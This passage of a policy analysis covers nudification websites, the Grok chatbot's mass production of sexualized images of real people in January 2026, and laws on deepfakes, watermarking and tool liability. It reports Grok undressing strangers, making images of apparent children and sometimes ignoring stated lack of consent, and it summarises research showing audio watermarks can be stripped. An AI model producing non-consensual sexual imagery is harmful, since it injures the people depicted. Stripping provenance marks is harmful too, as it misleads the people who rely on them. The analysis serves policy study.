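Third-party sign-in buttons are easier to replace, because a site that loses them can ask for an email address, which Köver describes as all a new user typically needs. WIRED reported in August 2024 that 16 large nudification sites let users log in with accounts from companies such as Google, Apple and Discord. After WIRED contacted them, Apple and Discord said they had removed the developer accounts involved. A year later, Google's sign-in still appeared on 54 of the 85 sites in Indicator's study.

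In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could undress people in photos. Apple removed 28 of them, and Google suspended some as well. The group counted 705 million downloads, but many of the apps were general photo editors or face swappers, and most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with nudity. Removing apps makes these tools harder for children to come across, but it doesn't affect websites that open in a phone's browser, like the ten in the audit.

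Nudification services gain new customers through ads, which have been hard to keep off social media. Meta sued the company behind one service in June 2025 after repeatedly removing its ads from Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company kept finding ways around the ad review process. In December 2026, Mantzarlis and Shultz still found ads on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites they examined.

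The evidence on cutting off payments is less direct. Visa and Mastercard don't deal directly with each website, and an operator who loses one payment processor can try another or accept cryptocurrency. The Civitai case suggests that cutting off card payments can work quickly, but Civitai had a large business in lawful images and could keep it by giving up models of real people. A nudification site can't give up the offending part of its business and keep the rest. Without card payments, it would probably lose casual customers but not change what it does.

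Courts and prosecutors can put pressure on several of these companies at once. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024, and within about a year ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. But links to a site can remain online after it is shut down. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found 47 Google results for one deepfake site more than a month after authorities had seized its domain.

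Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 members, 46 of them women, were "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. Only eight, all women, had manipulated images online at the time. The 50 include members found through outdated search results and 22 who appeared on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a person's biography or portrait. These gateways are a gap in the ban, because a page that links to an AI system doesn't necessarily offer one itself.

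The Commission began with the largest companies through which people reach these tools. On December 2 it sent requests for information to the Apple App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It asked how they had assessed the risk of fueling gender-based violence and how they prevent users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The requests don't require any company to remove anything, but they can lead to a formal investigation.

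They also leave out most of the services a website needs to operate. One of the main complaints in *Targeted and Ignored* is that the Digital Services Act places its strongest duties on very large platforms and search engines. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to be legally required to check whom they serve, and to be liable if they fail to prevent abuse. Such a duty would matter most for companies like Cloudflare, which the websites use every day and which the Commission left out of its requests.

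### When the ban can be judged

An audit on the first morning of the ban can't show whether the law works. No authority had had time to investigate a site, hear its operator and issue an order, and Austria had no authority to do so. The audit does show that nine of the ten largest sites stayed in the market despite more than four months' notice and the threat of a fine.

A fairer test would repeat the audit after national authorities have acted on their first complaints. It should cover the sites that are most visited by then as well as the original ten, because an operator can reopen under another name within days. The 6.3 million EU visits in October provide a baseline, but a drop from that figure could be misleading because a visit from Berlin through a server in New York would be counted as American.

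Schools, police forces and victim-support groups could provide better evidence by recording how often people report new fake nudes and, when known, the kind of tool used. If reports fell along with traffic to the websites, the ban would probably be helping. If reports stayed level while traffic fell, people might have moved to new sites or to models on their own computers, which the authorities would find much harder to reach.

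## The same harm from a large hosted model: Grok in January 2026

Some nudification websites already seem to use large general models, so small size may not be what makes a model harmful. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a good test of this. xAI also owns the social network X, where Grok has an account. In late 2025, any user could reply to another person's photo, tag the account and ask for an altered version, which Grok then posted publicly in the same thread. People used this to undress strangers in photos, and simple requests were enough, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

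In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between December 25 and January 1, and 20,000 images Grok made that week. About 95% of the mentions were replies, nearly all under someone else's post. A Google vision model classified 53% of the images as showing a person in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar results. Only 6% showed a public figure the model could identify, so most of the targets were probably ordinary users or minor influencers, unlike the famous women in Civitai's library.

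The number of images Grok posted jumped after December 31, when Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

On January 8, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users. The separate Grok app stayed free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). About a week later, X announced that nobody could use the account to edit photos of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked newly generated images of that kind in countries where they are illegal (*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*). Conger and colleagues found that these rules did not apply to Grok's app or website, where users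 could still make sexual content in private.

### Estimating the number of images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million it estimated Grok had made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting estimates of 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 that probably showed children.

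Those figures are less exact than they look. With a random sample of this size, the estimate of three million has a sampling margin of error of about 30,000 images in either direction. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally much wider, roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for classification errors, and it is hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19.

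Conger and colleagues at the New York Times analyzed 525,000 images from the first week of January, using one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized pictures of women. The Center's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children.

The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over 24 hours on January 5 and 6 (The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026)). The Times estimate works out to about 8,300 an hour and the Center's to 11,400, so the three are roughly similar in scale. All three counts are based only on what the images show, so they may include some people who asked for the edit themselves.

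### What each restriction changed

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualized images an hour, counted by Oh | 6,700 (January 5–6) | About 1,500 (after the paywall) |
| Share of image requests from verified users, AI Forensics | 22% | Nearly all (after the paywall) |
| Share of images showing minimal clothing, AI Forensics | About half (December 25–January 1) | Below 10% (January 13–14) |

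The figure of 1,500 comes from The Gentle Light, a news aggregator, and is the least reliable in the table, but it fits the second row. Oh's count fell to 22% of its earlier level, and verified users had made 22% of the images before the paywall. These percentages would match if the paywall removed the free users and the paying users carried on as before.

The later fall in the share of revealing images probably had a different cause. If paying users were still making the same requests, a content filter is the most likely explanation. AI Forensics took its second sample on or just before the day X announced its new rules, so xAI may have begun filtering before the announcement. Some of the decline could also have come from users losing interest, which is hard to rule out without a comparable group of unrestricted users.

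The filter was far from complete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. After X announced the new rules, nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and Grok sometimes made sexualized pictures even when they said the person had not consented.

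### Whether model size explains the harm

DeepNude took around 10^18 FLOP to train and ran on a home computer, while Grok is a leading general-purpose chatbot that runs in data centers. Both undressed people in photos. A large model can therefore do the same harm as a small one, though Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse plain requests to undress someone.

Grok's own record is stronger evidence. The share of revealing images fell from about half to below a tenth in two weeks, and nothing suggests that xAI trained a different model in that time. The rules also differed between products. While the account on X became stricter, AI Forensics found that the overwhelming majority of the content in 2,000 user conversations with Grok depicted nudity or sexual activity.

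These differences point to the company's choices. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents reportedly showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

Compute-based law did place some duties on xAI at the time. The company had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. AI Forensics points out that the chapter commits signatories to identify risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A law built around a compute threshold therefore came close to addressing the harm, but the code is voluntary, and the Commission could not enforce the underlying duties until August 2026, seven months after the episode.

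It was also unclear which model the compute threshold applied to. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* identifies the image generator as Aurora, which xAI paired with the chatbot. If regulators treated the two as separate models, the chatbot could exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold while the image generator fell below it. AI Forensics proposed relying on Grok's reach through X instead of compute. The Commission might be able to do this under its power to designate models below the threshold.

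California's SB 53 had just taken effect, but its safety duties concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Generating sexual images on a large scale does not meet that definition, however much compute the developer used.

### Removing images after publication

Removal duties don't depend on model size because they apply to the finished picture. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. The removal requirement covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The civil penalty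 is $53,088 per violation.

A victim must first report the image to the platform. If the image is still up after 48 hours, the victim can complain to the Federal Trade Commission through a website described in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

The FTC's first known enforcement step was to send warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. It said the companies appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. A company could set up a working removal process and satisfy this part of the Act while continuing to sell fake nudes. The rule is also poorly suited to a site that gives each picture to a single customer, who then shares it somewhere else.

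The 48-hour duty would have had limited effect on Grok even if it had applied in January. At Oh's rate of 6,700 images an hour, about 320,000 would have been online at any time if every victim had reported each image the moment it appeared and X had taken the full 48 hours to remove it. But many victims would not have known about the images, and other people could have saved and reposted them. An altered copy is not identical, so the victim may have to report it again.

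The Act covers exposed private parts, sexual fluids and sexual acts, but Grok usually refused to generate nudity on X and put people in revealing clothes instead. Many of its pictures, including most of those that put women in bikinis, would therefore not have qualified for removal. X's own rules might have helped these women, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* that victims' complaints to the platform went unanswered. Of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample, 29% were still accessible on January 15, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

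Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take down illegal content "swiftly" once they know about it, but sets no deadline in hours. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that platforms must also assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering intimate image abuse. Ofcom, the UK regulator, can therefore act against a platform with poor safeguards without waiting for each victim to report an image. In September 2026 it warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom (2026)).

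### Pressure on one operator

X changed its rules before any regulator had reached a finding against it. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, and the European Commission ordered X on January 8 to preserve its documents about Grok. By January 12, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its case. California's attorney general followed on January 14, around the time X announced the block on edits. The threat of action seems to have changed X's rules before the legal process could, although public anger also put pressure on the company.

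An Amsterdam court issued the clearest order so far on March 26. Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit against online sexual abuse, had sued xAI and X. The companies argued that they had already taken measures, but Offlimits had made a video of a nude person with Grok shortly before the hearing, according to Malay Mail (2026). The court barred the use of Grok to digitally undress Dutch residents without their explicit permission. It also prohibited X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still use it to make illegal images, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

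The penalty is €100,000 a day up to €10 million, so it stops growing after 100 days. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives. xAI could comply by blocking such edits for everyone, which would be simpler than finding out where each person lives.

Other cases have moved more slowly. In October 2026, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet issued a provisional finding. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. For serious continuing violations, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw or internet providers to block the site. But it cannot investigate the separate Grok service for generating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation (Digital Watch's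 *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act still had no outcome in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and argues that platforms should not be able to leave out a service they have built into their product. Vergnolle also questions whether new rules such as the EU's nudification ban will help if regulators do not vigorously enforce existing ones.

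No one has even this partial control over a downloaded tool. DeepNude's developer withdrew the program within a day of the first news story, but people kept using their copies. When X put up its paywall, every free user of the account lost access at once. The operator of a hosted model also has income it can lose, and a court can question its staff and order it to keep documents.

The same central position let the harm grow quickly. Users didn't have to install anything or find a specialist website, and X supplied the photos and an audience. MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023, fewer than the number of sexualized images Grok was posting in a single day. Videos take more work to make, so the comparison shows the speed of Grok's output better than the relative harm.

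Comparisons with nudification websites are less certain. Oh found that the other five leading sites averaged 79 new undressed images an hour, compared with Grok's 6,700. But nudification websites usually show a picture only to the customer who ordered it, so researchers can't count those images. The ten sites that Indicator checked had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, or about 51,000 an hour. If one visit in ten produced a picture, the sites together would have made about 5,000 an hour, not far below Grok's output at its worst.

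People whom X had turned away could also use those sites or Grok's own app. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that combats child sexual abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. The before-and-after counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X, so they can't show how much of the abuse moved to the app or other services.

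## Laws that turn on what a tool does or is made for

Laws that ignore training compute can cover both Grok and the nudification websites, despite their enormous difference in size. Some of these laws are function rules, which cover every tool that does a certain job, such as generating speech, whatever its maker intended. Others use a purpose test and cover only tools that someone designed, adapted or marketed for a prohibited use. China and the European Union have function rules for synthetic media. Britain and Tennessee have purpose tests, and a US Senate committee has approved a bill that contains one.

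The effect of these laws depends on the tool. A general voice cloner with open weights, such as ZONOS3-Mini, has many lawful uses. A LoRA adapter that a hobbyist trained on photos of one actress can do little except generate images of her. A nudification website can be used on anyone, but only to make fake nude images.

### China's consent and labeling rules

China's Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services took effect in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means using deep learning and similar techniques to produce text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Under Article 14, anyone who provides a tool for editing faces, voices or other biometric information must prompt users to notify the person whose information they are editing and to obtain that person's "separate consent," which means consent to that particular use.

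The company only has to remind users that they must get consent, so a notice like the tick-boxes that Consumer Reports found on voice-cloning websites might be enough. Other articles also require the company to verify users' real identities, keep logs and add a mark to the output. It must add a conspicuous label as well if an imitated voice or a swapped face could confuse the public.

The provisions apply to "technical supporters" and to companies that run a service. Under Article 15, members of either group that supply models or templates for generating or editing faces and voices must carry out a security assessment. This requirement could cover the publisher of an open voice cloner. But the provisions regulate internet services offered in mainland China, so they largely do not apply to a San Francisco publisher who offers no service on the mainland, or to someone who runs a downloaded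 copy at home.

A second set of rules, the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, took effect in September 2025. Services must add a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one. App stores must ask whether an app generates synthetic content and check its labeling. A user can request a file without the visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's duty to label it and must keep a log for at least six months.

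China has enforced its AI rules on a large scale. In June 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, reported on the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse, whose targets included nudification apps and the unauthorized cloning of faces and voices. Authorities had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. These totals combine many kinds of violation, so they don't show how many nudification apps or voice cloners disappeared, or how many came back.

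People can also sue. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ordered two companies to pay 250,000 yuan to a voice actor whose audiobook recordings had been used to make a text-to-speech product. The case depended on whether listeners could recognize the actor and whether the actor had agreed to that use. The court relied on China's Civil Code, which protects a person's voice, so the actor didn't need a special law on AI tools.

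### The EU's duty to mark synthetic media

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a "machine-readable format," so that software can detect that AI made or altered it. This duty applies regardless of how much compute was used in training, and the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover it.

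According to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), a system that first reached the European market on or after August 2, 2026 had to comply from the start, while providers of older systems had until December 2. Professional users, whom the Act calls deployers, have had to disclose deepfakes since August 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the Act also covers American businesses whose AI outputs reach people in the EU.

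Article 50 does not mention the consent of the person imitated. A company that clones a stranger's voice satisfies it by marking the recording, although data protection law may still prohibit the clone.

The article also applies only to AI systems, not to models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) define its scope and, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, only encourage model providers to build in marks. The distinction is hard to apply to ZONOS3-Mini, which Zyphra released in November 2026, too late to qualify for the transition period for older systems. The weights are a model, but Zyphra also supplied code for running them and a browser version, which a regulator could reasonably call a system. Another company that built an app around the weights would have had to mark the audio.

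The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the Act. The Commission's web page on the code reports about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026. Companies that don't sign have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. Signatories normally mark audio, images and video with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. They must also offer a free detector. According to Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, the code uses two layers because the Commission has not found any single technique that meets the Act's standard.

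Metadata can hold a detailed and reliable record, but it often disappears when someone converts a file or records it from a loudspeaker. A watermark stays with the sound, but it holds much less information and a detector may misread it.

### How audio watermarks work and how well they survive

An audio watermark is a faint signal added to a recording:

y = x + w

Here x is the original sound, w is the watermark and y is what people hear. In AudioSeal, a method that researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria published in 2024, one neural network creates w and another, the detector, looks for it. The developers trained the two together, penalizing the first if the watermark became audible and the detector if it missed a watermark or found one in clean audio. They also distorted the sound before it reached the detector, so that the networks learned to use signals that survive ordinary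 editing. The detector scores each of the 16,000 measurements in a second of sound, which lets it find a few cloned words inside a genuine recording.

A watermark can also carry a short message, for example to identify the model that made the clip. Suppose a scheme hides 16 bits and its detector looks for one particular message. In clean audio, each bit the detector reads is effectively a coin toss, so all 16 match by accident once in 2^16, or 65,536, clips. Editing may damage a few bits, and the operator might therefore accept a match on 14 of the 16. The chance of a false match then becomes:

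(1 + 16 + 120) / 65,536 ≈ 0.2%

The three numbers in the bracket are the numbers of ways to get zero, one or two bits wrong. If a platform checks a million genuine clips, the strict rule wrongly flags about 15 and the lenient rule about 2,100. A longer message reduces false flags but is harder to hide in a short clip. The EU's requirements that marks be "robust" and "reliable" can therefore conflict.

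Independent tests of audio watermarking schemes have given worse results than developers usually report for their own. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues reproduced nine schemes for *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025) and tested them against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings. The distortions included ordinary signal processing, playing the sound aloud and recording it again, and passing it through other AI models. None of the schemes withstood all of them.

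That result alone doesn't make watermarks useless, since some distortions would also ruin a clip for a fraudster. In *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025), O'Reilly, Jin and colleagues report a more worrying result, that someone who knew nothing about the scheme could remove leading speech watermarks with little loss of sound quality. They attribute this to the mark being added after a model has generated the speech, which places it in fine detail that a listener doesn't need.

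Even a perfect watermark would help only where somebody checks for it. A social network can scan every upload, and an investigator can run a detector on a saved voicemail, but someone who answers a phone call hears only the voice. Widespread watermarking could also make unmarked fakes more convincing, if people come to assume that a recording without a watermark is real.

### Why marks in open models depend on the user

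A hosted service can watermark a file before the customer receives it. But some downloadable models, such as Chatterbox, use separate code to add the watermark, and users can leave that code out.

Signed metadata has a similar weakness. A digital signature proves where a file came from because only the signer holds a secret key. A program that signs its own output on a home computer must keep the key on that computer, where a determined user may find it and use it to sign anything. The European Commission's code makes an exception for this kind of local use in its rules on protecting keys.

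A developer can instead train the model to generate sound that already contains the watermark. In *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (2024), San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues did this by watermarking a music generator's training data. After they fine-tuned the model, a detector still recognized more than 75% of its output while wrongly flagging one clean clip in a thousand. This could work well against people who never think about the watermark. It doesn't stop someone willing to alter the model or process its output, and it doesn't cover older models that were never watermarked.

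According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the EU's code suggested that open developers encode marks in the weights during training. The final code only encourages signatories who provide models to do this. Other providers must prohibit users from removing metadata, but open-source releases need only describe leaving it in place as good practice. According to the code, "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed."

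### Britain's offenses on tools

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force in England and Wales on June 29, 2026, makes it an offense to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use as "a generator of purported intimate images." The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a file of model weights qualifies. It is less clear whether the EU's nudification ban covers files that someone merely shares.

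The prosecution has to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was made or supplied for that use. It does not have to prove what the maker intended. A website's name, advertisements and sample pictures could be evidence. The defendant can then avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent.

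The user commits a different offense. *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, part of an earlier British law, makes it a crime to intentionally create a purported intimate image of an adult without consent. The prosecution must also prove that the user did not reasonably believe the person had consented. Unlike the EU's ban, this offense applies to a private individual who makes one picture at home.

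The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* treats tools for making child sexual abuse images more severely. Section 72 would make it an offense to possess such a tool as well as to make or supply one, with a maximum sentence of five years. A possession ban can cover copies on people's own computers, which the rules on suppliers cannot. Someone who neither knew nor had reason to suspect what a file was for would have a defense. The section was still not in force in August 2026.

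### Permission to test models

Strict laws on images can prevent developers from testing what their models can produce. David Hanson, a Home Office minister, explained to the House of Lords in November 2025 that companies were "legally blocked, or face[d] significant legal risk" if they tested whether a model could make child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images (Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Companies therefore risked committing a crime if they checked whether a safeguard had failed.

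The Act therefore lets the government create defenses for testers it has authorized. Ministers told the Lords that these testers would face "rigorous conditions" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)). AI developers and child-protection charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation could be authorized, according to the government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The power took effect on June 29, 2026, but it does not protect testers until the government makes detailed regulations.

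This is close to the legal protection that Mantzarlis wanted for investigators of nudification websites in the EU. But the British regulations can cover only listed offenses, and the new offense on nudification tools isn't on the list. The omission could affect a researcher who adapts an open model to test how easily it can be trained to undress people in photos, though it may not matter to someone who only uploads a photo to a website. The tool offense doesn't cover use or possession, and the offense of creating an image is on the list. Ofcom's staff have their own defense, and the government can add offenses to the list.

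### Tennessee's law and the NO FAKES bill

American states have mostly left these problems to the people whose voice or likeness was used. Eight states now have laws specifically on AI-generated replicas, though some protect mainly performers or the dead, according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, also lets people sue anyone who distributes software or another tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce an individual's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. A court can order the distributor to stop and award damages. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract, which helps singers who can't afford a lawyer.

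The word "function" may make the Tennessee clause broader than an ordinary purpose test, because a tool could do something its maker never intended. How much broader depends on who counts as "an individual." The clause could cover a general voice cloner if the term includes anyone whose recording a user supplies, but most cloners would fall outside it if the tool has to target a particular person.

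The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill in Congress, would largely settle that question in favor of general tools. A distributor would be liable for a product or service that is "primarily designed" to make unauthorized digital replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals," that has little other commercial use, or that the distributor markets for making such replicas. The bill expressly protects suppliers of products that are merely capable of making replicas.

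A person suing most distributors of a tool would also have to prove that the distributor knew the product was of the prohibited kind or deliberately avoided finding out. A website that hosts other people's uploads is generally liable only after it has received a formal notice or a court order, or has deliberately avoided receiving one. CMS, another law firm, puts the damages for an online service at up to $750,000 per product or service.

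The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate six days later. Both houses still have to pass it. Senator Blackburn's office wrote in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* that the bill would override future state laws on digital replicas, which suggests that Tennessee's law would survive.

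### Who would be liable for the three tools

| Law | General open voice cloner | Adapter for one person | Nudification website |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's deep synthesis provisions | Service must prompt for consent; publisher may need a security assessment | Service offering it must prompt for consent | Must prompt for consent |
| EU, Article 50 | System must mark audio; weights alone are outside | System that runs it must mark images | Must mark images |
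| UK nudification-tool offense | Not covered | Depends on how someone made or offered it | Covered |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Unclear | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| NO FAKES bill | Protected unless made or marketed for unauthorized replicas | Covered | Unclear |

For the voice cloner, the only clear duties come from the function rules. A European authority would have to show that Zyphra had placed a system on the market and that its audio carried no adequate mark. It would not have to prove a victim, a fraud or a lack of consent. The British offenses do not apply because they concern images. Under the NO FAKES bill, a person whose voice a scammer had copied could sue Zyphra only by showing that the company designed or marketed the model to imitate particular people without permission. Zyphra's ordinary technical report is poor evidence of that.

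Someone who turned ZONOS3-Mini into a download called "Sound like this singer" would be in a different position, because the singer could use that name to show what the product was for. This would be true even though nearly all of the underlying technology came from Zyphra.

Purpose tests suit the adapter best, since a file that draws one actress has an obvious purpose. In Tennessee or under the NO FAKES bill, the actress could sue the uploader if she could show that the adapter produced a recognizable likeness of her without authorization. The federal bill would also require proof of what the uploader knew, which is easy when the uploader has put her name in the title. Article 50 would instead place a duty on whoever runs the image generator that loads the adapter, because the adapter is only part of a model.

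The British offense depends more on the circumstances. An adapter trained on red-carpet photos and advertised with ordinary portraits would probably fall outside it, even if buyers combined that adapter with a sexual adapter. If the uploader had instead advertised it with fake nudes, a jury could easily decide that it was for making more.

A nudification website is the clearest case under British law. The operator offers a service, its advertisements show what the service is for, and a tick-box is unlikely to count as taking all reasonable steps. In the EU, Article 50 requires the site to mark its pictures, but a machine-readable mark doesn't help a woman whose classmates are sharing a picture of her. The ban in Article 5 is more useful. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that it covers systems designed to make such material.

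The NO FAKES bill does not clearly cover the website. The site can make nude images of anyone, so its operator could argue that it was not designed for "a specifically identified individual." A victim could answer that the site identifies someone each time a customer uploads a photo, and that it has hardly any other commercial use. That answer is plausible, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a few words to cover tools that make sexual images of any real person.

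### Dual-use tools

The main weakness of purpose tests is that a tool with legitimate uses can do as much harm as one without them. DeepFaceLab's developers presented it as visual effects software, but people could use it unmodified to impersonate others in video calls. Developers who want to avoid liability can describe only a product's legitimate uses and leave users to find the harmful ones.

The three alternatives in the NO FAKES bill closely follow a part of US copyright law that has banned tools for breaking copy protection since 1998, and courts have a long record of applying it. The company 321 Studios sold software for copying DVDs and argued that customers had a right to back up discs they owned. In 2004 a federal court in California ordered it to stop, and it closed within months. The customers' lawful reasons for copying did not protect the company, because the court looked at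 the part of the software that unlocked the discs, which had no other function.

A court could analyze a voice cloner in the same way. The lawful uses are obvious if the court describes the function as reading text aloud, but if it looks only at the component that captures a stranger's voice from a recording, it would have to ask how often people use that component with permission. Kyutai publishes separate versions with and without cloning, which would make the narrower view easier to argue. The NO FAKES bill's protection for "merely capable" products makes a ruling on that basis less likely. That seems reasonable for a law with damages this large, since dubbing studios and people who are losing their speech need the same component.

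Britain's offense deals with dual use better. It applies to someone who adapts a general model, and a jury can consider how that person offers the model. The reasonable-steps defense also gives suppliers a reason to add safeguards. But a supplier of a general image editor faces some uncertainty because the Act doesn't say which steps are reasonable for a downloadable model.

### The cost to harmless tools

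Function rules apply whether or not a tool has a bad purpose, so they also cover audiobook readers, film studios and students. The burden on these users depends on the duty. Adding an existing watermark to synthetic speech costs little, and few people need to hide that a navigation app uses a computer voice. Providing the free detector that the European code requires is more of a burden. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use of an expensive detector, but it has to keep some version available and replace any version it withdraws. For a hobbyist with an app and no income, a shared detector from the model's developer may be the only practical option.

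Consent duties are more burdensome. Someone who records their own voice before throat surgery can easily consent, but a satirist will rarely get permission from a politician, and a family may disagree over the voice of a dead parent. The NO FAKES bill has exceptions for news, satire and parody, but they don't cover replicas that depict sexually explicit conduct. China's rules also require real names and logs, which help investigators find fraudsters but also give the state a record of who satirized whom. For most small tools, a marking duty is easier to justify than identity checks on every user, even though it prevents less misuse.

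### Anonymous and foreign developers

Neither kind of law can be enforced without somebody to hold responsible. Britain's tool offense covers acts abroad by British nationals and organizations, but not acts by a foreign company entirely outside the country. A prosecutor might argue that offering a service to customers in England counts as acting there. Even if a court agreed, the police would still have to find the operator and get them extradited.

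The copyright cases show that a judgment works better against a company than against a file that anyone can copy. DeCSS, a small program that unscrambled DVDs, appeared online in 1999. American courts stopped a magazine from posting it or linking to it, but copies spread anyway, and a Norwegian court acquitted one of its developers, who lived in Norway. The law did shut down 321 Studios, a company with products in shops.

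Lawmakers have responded by giving duties to intermediaries. China gives them to app stores and social platforms. Britain exempts a host that didn't know what a user had uploaded, if it removes the file promptly once it knows. The NO FAKES bill protects hosts that respond to notices. When a notice concerns a video or recording, sites built around user uploads must also remove matching copies uploaded after the site has processed the notice. They can recognize these copies by a digital fingerprint, much like the hashes that Civitai's archivists used.

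That matching duty covers works that contain a replica, but not tools that make replicas. An actress who found an adapter for generating her likeness on Hugging Face could have it removed. If the uploader posted the same file again under the name "Test model," she would have to find it and send another notice.

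## Capability triggers and the precedent of biological design tools

A law can also use a capability trigger, under which duties begin when tests show that a model can perform a specified task, such as copying a stranger's voice closely. The trigger covers only models that do the task well, whatever their developers say about them. A function rule also covers models that clone voices badly, and a purpose test depends on how the developer made or presented the tool.

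Lawmakers who want a capability trigger have to define the capability, choose a test for it, and set the score that activates the trigger. They also have to decide who runs the test and when, and what happens to a model that reaches that score.

The leading AI companies have written triggers like this for their own models, but usually without all of these parts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' wording on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on an outcome, "additional expected harm at severe scale," while the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds depends on an ability, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's lower threshold but not Google DeepMind's. The companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a model has crossed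 either one.

Anterola and colleagues propose to base common pass marks on expected harm:

E[H] = N × P × h

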